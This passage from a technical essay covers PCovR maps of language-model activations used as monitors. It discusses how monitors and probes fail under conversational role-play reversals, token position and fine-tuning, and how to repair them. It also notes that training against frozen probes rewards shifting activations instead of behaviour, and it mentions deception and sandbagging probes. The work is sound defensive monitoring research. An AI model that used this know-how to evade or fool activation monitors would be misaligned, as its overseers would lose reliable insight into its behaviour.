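- The layer may be too late. In Modell's experiments, release dates stayed readable in layers where changing them had no effect.
- The network may keep a second copy elsewhere, which ablating one axis leaves intact.
- The prompts may leave no room for change. With moderate steering, Shafran and Geva found that about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. A prompt that the model refuses half the time is therefore a better test than one it never refuses.
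- The direction may help on some prompts and hurt on others, so that the average effect is near zero.

A single failed intervention therefore shows only that this change, at this layer and on these prompts, didn't affect the behaviour. If both ablation and swapping on borderline prompts failed at several layers, that would be a good reason to stop describing the map as an account of how the model produces the behaviour.

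### Generative principal component regression

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they use a statistical model to choose where to stimulate the brain. *Generative Principal Component Regression via Variational Inference* (Talbot, Keller and colleagues, 2024) examines supervised autoencoders. The encoder turns brain recordings into a few factors that must predict an outcome, and the decoder reconstructs the recordings from those factors. Researchers use the decoder's loadings to choose stimulation targets. But training can put the predictive information into the encoder alone, and then the loadings don't describe it.

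Their method removes the separate encoder. It fits a linear factor model with parameters θ by maximising

Σ log p(x) + μ E[log p(y | z)]

where x is a recording, y the outcome, z the factors and μ the weight on prediction. The expectation uses the values of z that the factor model itself infers from x, so the loadings have to carry any information that helps prediction.

In a simulation with 440 variables, the outcome depended on the factor with the least variance. Talbot and colleagues then imitated stimulation by raising ten variables chosen at random from the fifty with the largest loadings.

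| Method | AUC, separate encoder | AUC, factor model or regression on components | Average shift in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component regression | – | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Supervised autoencoder | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Generative principal component regression | – | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Recordings from mice showed the same disagreement. The factors inferred from the autoencoder's loadings distinguished social from non-social activity no better than chance. Generative principal component regression matched ridge regression on this task, with an AUC of 0.57. Talbot and colleagues didn't stimulate any animals to compare the methods, so the evidence for better interventions comes only from simulation.

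PCovR can have the same disagreement, because its weights act as the encoder and its loadings as the decoder. In the two-feature example, the coordinate computed from the weights explains 86% of the target's variance. Computed from the loadings alone, as in a one-factor model with equal noise in every column, it explains only 42%. The two versions correlate at 0.89, so they would look similar on a plot. Computing both is a quick check before steering. If the loadings predict the target much less well than the weights, they may mostly describe something other than the behaviour. Generative principal component regression may then provide better candidates for steering, but it lacks PCovR's exact solution.

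### Uses for a correlational map

A map can be informative about a network even without causal evidence. A monitor only needs to predict behaviour reliably on the inputs it will receive, whatever the cause. A map can also help a researcher decide which cases to read first, such as an answered prompt that sits among the refusals.

Talbot and colleagues note that scientists regularly use factor models to develop hypotheses and choose targets for experiments. These uses don't require very accurate predictions. According to their paper, an AUC of 0.57 was enough in earlier work to design brain stimulation that changed the social behaviour of mice.

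## When the features change

A monitor built on a PCovR map works only while the network encodes the behaviour as it did in the fitting data. A fitted map is based on one set of column means, one covariance and one linear relation to the target. A network's features are non-stationary if any of these three changes with token position, context or further training. Each change affects a fixed map differently, and the most harmful one can leave the plot looking normal.

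### Three kinds of change

If the mean shifts, every activation moves by the same vector d and every point on the map moves by dW. The points keep their positions relative to each other, and measures based on ranking, such as AUC, stay the same, but every prediction is wrong by the same extra amount. If d is at right angles to the weights, the points don't move, and the shift shows up only in the reconstruction loss.

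If the covariance changes, the activations vary in new directions or vary together in new ways. Any variation that the map's axes miss raises the reconstruction loss and may also worsen prediction.

If the relation between the activations and the target changes, the same activation corresponds to a different behaviour. The points stay in the same place on the map, but their predicted values are wrong.

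The table applies these changes to the two-feature map at α = 0.5, keeping its means, weights, loadings and prediction coefficient fixed. Each loss is the squared error divided by the variance of the new data.

| Change | Reconstruction loss | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| The larger feature's mean shifts by one standard deviation | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| A new, unrelated feature adds half as much variance again | 0.54 | 0.14 |
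| The two features become correlated at −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| The target reverses sign | 0.31 | 3.57 |

When the features become correlated, the target is still exactly 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, so a full regression would predict it perfectly. The map does worse because its single coordinate gives the larger feature too much weight and the smaller one too little. With a negative correlation, these two errors reinforce each other, while the target's variance falls by about half. A map can therefore be more fragile than a probe, because it loses some predictive information to improve reconstruction.

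The reversal is the worst case. The map predicts qt, where t is the coordinate and q = 0.925 is its correlation with the original target. The original loss was 1 − q² = 0.14. If the target becomes −y, the loss is

‖−y − qt‖² = 1 + 2q² + q² = 1 + 3q² ≈ 3.57

Always guessing the mean would score 1. The formula for reconstruction loss doesn't include the target, so that loss stays at exactly 0.31. Neither it nor any other check that uses only activations can detect the failure.

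After a reversal, the coordinate is still informative, with a correlation of −0.93 with the target. Refitting the single number q on new labels would bring the loss back to 0.14. If the target had instead become 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂, refitting q would reduce the loss only to 0.86, so the map would need new axes.

A reversal that affects only some inputs is easy to miss in an average. If one prompt in fifty reversed, the overall prediction loss would rise from 0.14 to 0.21, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation between test sets.

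### Reversals within a conversation

The clearest evidence of such a partial reversal comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers looked for a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions about basic science and about the model itself, paired each question with both answers, and fitted a penalised logistic regression to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". To test the direction in a new context, they subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's score for each question and added up the differences. A negative total means that false answers score higher than true ones overall.

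The first version scored false answers higher than true ones after a user declared it "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of wrong answers. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The regression might have found a direction for the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, and the new direction tracked truth with or without that instruction.

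They then replayed two prepared conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The new direction still ranked the answers to general questions correctly, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The reversal appeared in nearly every layer where the direction could be read reliably, starting about a third of the way through the network.

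In the consciousness conversation, the scores of true and false answers both moved towards the false side, so the mean shifted as well as the relation. The general questions may be slightly less stable than they appear, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well it classified those questions within the conversations.

Several variations help to explain the reversal:

- When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the result was similar to replaying someone else's.
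- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the direction reversed back and forth as Gemma took each side.
- Science-fiction stories had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed almost nothing, and one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed somewhat more.
- After the chakra conversation, an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers undid part of the reversal, but the total stayed negative.
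- The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model changed little.

Lampinen and colleagues think the activations reflect the role the model is playing, and see no need to assume that its knowledge or beliefs have changed. The scripted argument is the strongest evidence for this, because a lasting change in the model's knowledge would not switch with every speaker. The weak effect of stories also fits, because a story doesn't give the model a role to play.

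They also tested steering with a separate direction, read just before the answer. Adding this vector made "Yes" more likely in an empty context but "No" more likely after the chakra conversation. Its effect on the consciousness questions was about the same before and after the conversation. A steering vector that passes a test in one long conversation could therefore have the opposite effect in another.

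The study has important limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It covers few conversations and concepts. The main measurements come after the answer, so they can't easily show whether the direction influences what the model says. Asking the question may itself change the role. The mechanism is unknown. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't test the main finding on it.

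The labels in this study were fixed, but Gemma's answers changed along with its activations. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A PCovR map of the model's answers might therefore have stayed accurate where a map of the truth reversed, though this is speculative.

### Position in the text

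Activations also change in more ordinary text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B vary with a token's position. They estimated the number of active directions at each position as

1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the shares of the activations' total squared length along each direction. Four equal shares give 4. Shares of 90% and 10%, as in the two-feature example, give 1.2. The estimate rose steadily with position. When the researchers shuffled the tokens' activations within each text, it stayed nearly constant, so the increase depends on token order. The formula doesn't subtract the mean, however, so a large shared component that fades after the first few tokens would also produce an increase.

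A two-dimensional map becomes less complete as the number of directions grows. With ten equally strong directions, the best map has a reconstruction loss of 0.80, and with forty the loss is 0.95. The map's reconstruction loss can therefore rise towards the end of a long text even if it predicts the target equally well throughout.

The correlations changed too. Lubana and colleagues compared each token's activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier and found that the pattern of similarity depended on position. They also found that a combination of the 500 preceding activations can reproduce up to 80% of an activation's variance. Calculating that combination requires the current activation, so the figure doesn't measure how well earlier activations predict the current one. Not all of the 80% is due to context either, because in a layer 4,096 numbers wide, 500 random directions would capture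 about 12% of the variance if it were spread evenly.

This affects a PCovR map of individual tokens in two ways. Neighbouring rows are far from independent, so 200,000 tokens from 1,000 prompts contain much less evidence than 200,000 separate prompts would. Splitting and resampling the data by whole prompts avoids treating them as independent. Pooling the positions also mixes two sources of variation:

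pooled covariance = average covariance within positions + covariance of the position means

If the mean drifts along the text, the drift counts as variance to reconstruct, and a map axis may show little more than each token's position in the text. Colouring the points by position would reveal this. A map of last tokens has the same problem if the prompts differ greatly in length.

Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a predictable part and a new part. An attention layer produces the predictable part from a weighted combination of earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder encodes what remains. Training adjusts both so that the sum of their outputs reconstructs the activation. On web text, the method reconstructed Gemma's activations about as well as the best ordinary sparse autoencoders.

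The predictable part follows aspects of a text that change slowly. In stories written with clear scene changes, it was similar for tokens within a scene and differed between scenes. In chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's. The new part resembles the output of ordinary sparse autoencoders, with features for things like slang or universities.

On web text, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the new part. Since PCovR reconstructs variance, a map of whole activations would probably show mostly the new part. Fitting a separate map to each part might separate what a conversation is about from what the latest word adds, though nobody has tried it. The split worked in the middle layers of both networks, but about 80% of the way through Llama the new part dominated. Lubana and colleagues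 describe the splitting method as an untuned example and expect better versions.

### Probes after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, can change all three things that PCovR estimates. The maps of Chorna and colleagues' atomic networks stayed similar after fine-tuning, but the evidence from language models is more mixed. The language-model evidence all concerns probes rather than PCovR, but a PCovR axis is also a fixed set of weights on activations, so it should be vulnerable to the same changes.

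Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and applied them to updated versions of the same models. Some updates only quantised the model, storing its weights or activations with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of the quantised cases and 43% of the LoRA cases. The figure was 54% for QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model.

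The damage also depended heavily on what the probe detected:

| Probe | Typical AUC before update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations (synthetic) | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests against safe lookalikes | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

Duan suggests that personal information may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. If so, a strong ridge penalty or a larger α might make a PCovR map more durable, but the map might predict that information less well even before fine-tuning.

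*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* seems at first to contradict these results. That study trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples curated with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.03 on prompts like those used for training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set.

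The two studies can be reconciled. The successful probes used XSTest, a dataset that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones containing the same alarming words, and so did Duan's most stable probe in the table above. The distinction between safe and unsafe requests may be unusually durable, so neither study justifies assuming that a map of another behaviour will survive.

AUC can also stay the same when the mean shifts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that base-model probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, using the probes' default threshold. The probes ranked the prompts almost the same way on both, so a general rise in the scores could explain much of the difference. Such a rise would increase PCovR's prediction loss, and a map that predicts refusal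 rates would overestimate them.

Longer training can do more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes on small models fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, since a linear transformation plus a constant, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the loss, and the rest required stretching or shearing some directions. Duan similarly found that newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Leask and Al Moubayed report that simple transformations of the activation space partly explain some failures of probes after fine-tuning.

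### Why a rotation breaks a fixed map

If an update rotates every activation by the same matrix R, X becomes XR, and all distances and dot products between inputs stay the same. The PCovR matrix K̃ depends only on the dot products and the ridge predictions, and neither changes, so refitting would give the same map. But the old weights would project the new activations onto the wrong directions. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) makes the same point about probes, which can fail on a second model even if its activations have the same geometry as the first's.

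A map fitted to one version of a model may not work on another version, even if it is similar to the map fitted to that version. Applying the old weights to the new activations tests whether the old map still works.

The angle between two sets of weights is also a poor guide, because most directions in activation space hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes with weights w_A and w_B by

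w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well truth probes worked on new kinds of statement, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For PCovR, the equivalent is to place the same new inputs on an old and a refitted map and correlate their coordinates, after aligning the axes.

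### Nonlinear layers

The most effective direction for changing the behaviour can also differ from prompt to prompt, as it does on a kernel map, even if the network never changes. PCovR fits a linear relation between one layer and the behaviour, but the layers in between are nonlinear. If f(x) is the behaviour that follows from activation x, a small step v changes it by about ∇f(x)·v, and the gradient ∇f(x) depends on x.

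A map can fail badly when the behaviour is a product of two features. Suppose the behaviour is cx, where x has mean zero and c is +1 in one context and −1 in another. If the contexts are equally common, x has no correlation with the behaviour, and a map that uses x alone has a prediction loss of 1, although x predicts the behaviour perfectly within each context. If 90% of the inputs come from the first context, the lowest loss this map can reach over all inputs is 0.36, but its prediction has the wrong sign for every input from the second context.

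Transformers compute many products of this kind. Attention, for example, multiplies information from earlier tokens by weights that depend on the context. Lampinen and colleagues observed reversals that such products could cause, but they haven't established a mechanism. Deeper networks have more nonlinear steps between an early layer and the output, so a linear map of an early layer may hold only for similar inputs. Moving to a later layer doesn't always help, since Gemma's reversals persisted there.

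*From Directions to Regions* (2026) models this local structure by dividing activation space into regions and describing each with its own few directions of variation, using up to thousands of small subspaces. The method outperformed existing ones on benchmarks for locating concepts and using them to change the model's behaviour. This fits the results from atomic networks, where local linear maps between two networks' features had much smaller errors than a single global map.

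### Fitting across contexts

The simplest precaution is to include varied contexts in the training data. This works if some direction keeps the same relation to the target in every context, as when Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts and found a direction that still worked on them. But that direction reversed in the other two conversations, so training on one kind of change did not protect against another. If no consistent direction exists, pooling contexts averages opposite relations, as in the product example. Leaving out one context at a time and testing on it would show which of these cases applies.

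Restricting the map to directions that transfer well may also help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on three new datasets. Probes restricted to a few well-chosen principal components did almost as well as probes trained on the new data. Choosing the components in advance is harder. Selecting those that a language model rated as relevant closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. A researcher could fit PCovR to the selected components alone, but the reconstruction term can't select them, because it favours high-variance components whether or not they transfer.

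Separate maps for different contexts or positions are a proposal without any direct test. They also need a lot of data. Dividing 1,000 prompts among ten contexts leaves only 100 for each, against 4,096 columns. It would be cheaper to share as much as possible between contexts:

1. Keep one set of axes and subtract a separate mean for each context. This corrects shifts, but it also removes any real difference between the contexts, such as a higher refusal rate in one of them.
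2. If the predictions are still poor, fit separate prediction coefficients for each context. A two-dimensional map has only two per target, so a few dozen labelled prompts could be enough to correct a reversal.
3. Fit separate axes only if the existing coordinates no longer contain the information.

All three steps require knowing which context an input belongs to. Token position is always known, but the role a model is playing usually isn't. A classifier would have to infer it, and its mistakes would send inputs to the wrong map.

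### Repairing a map after an update

Refitting the map after each model update is the safest remedy. The algebra takes little time, but measuring behaviour with twenty runs on each of 1,000 prompts requires 20,000 responses. Duan's results show that retraining probes after fine-tuning usually works.

Realigning the activations takes less work because it needs no new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitted a linear transformation from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, while control transformations (random rotations and mismatched pairs of prompts) failed. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the probes often recovered much more. The personal-information probes, for example, returned to their AUC from before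 the update, about 0.86.

PCovR allows a shortcut. If T holds the training prompts' old map coordinates and X′ their centred activations in the updated model, then new weights are

W′ = X′⁺T

or preferably a ridge regression of T on X′. This needs neither labels nor the old model, only the prompts and their stored coordinates. If the update was an invertible linear transformation and the training activations cover all the directions that matter, the new weights put every input back where it was. The shortcut follows from the algebra and from the success of realignment with probes, but nobody has tested it.

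Realignment restores agreement with the old map, which is not always desirable. It suits labels that don't depend on the model, such as Duan's labels for whether a text contains personal information. But refusal rates can change with the model. If fine-tuning taught the model to answer requests it used to refuse, realignment would put those requests back among the refusals. For measured behaviour, realignment can therefore only supplement new measurements.

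Anchored coordinates don't need realigning after a pure rotation. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by the angles between its activation and those of several hundred fixed example inputs. Rotating or uniformly scaling all the activations leaves these angles unchanged, but shifting the mean changes them. Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's fine-tuning test, and their probes held up better than standard ones.

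The probes also worked on entirely different models, keeping at least 85% of their advantage over chance on average. Some failed, though. On GPT-OSS-20B, for example, probes that predicted whether a maths solution would be correct were near chance, with an AUC of 0.52, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. PCovR could use the angles as its columns, so that maps of different models would have the same inputs. But the map's loadings would then describe changes in angles and couldn't serve directly as steering vectors.

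Developers need to take extra care if they train the model against the map. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes models with probe scores as part of the loss. If the probe is frozen, this training rewards moving activations across the probe's boundary, whether or not the model's behaviour improves. The paper compares frozen probes with probes that are updated or retrained as the model changes. A PCovR map used in training would also need to be updated or refitted, and developers would need to measure behaviour separately.

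### Fresh labelled checks

Researchers can get an early warning from unlabelled activations by comparing their recent mean, spread and reconstruction loss with the values from fitting. But these checks produce false alarms, because activations can move a long way without affecting prediction, as the rotated directions in the distilled models did. The checks also cannot detect a change in how the activations relate to the target, so only new labels can show that a map still predicts it.

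A small number of new labels is enough. If the errors are roughly normal, 50 new prompts are enough to estimate the mean squared error to within about 20% (one standard error), so a rise in prediction loss from 0.14 to 0.30 would be easy to notice. A full reversal would be obvious from a dozen prompts. For a refusal map, labelling 50 prompts with twenty runs each would take 1,000 responses.

The choice of prompts matters more. Fifty general science questions would have shown almost nothing wrong in Gemma's chakra conversation, while a few questions about chakras would have revealed the reversal. The check should therefore use prompts from the conversations the monitor runs on, including long conversations and role-play, and report the loss for each group separately.

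Duan also tested whether researchers can predict which probes to check first. Predictors trained on features such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy ranked probes by expected damage better than simple averages from past cases did. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, this ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures. The study covered only two language models, and the advantage was small on a model the predictor had not been trained on. For now, it is safer to recheck every map after any fine-tuning and to spot-check maps after quantisation.
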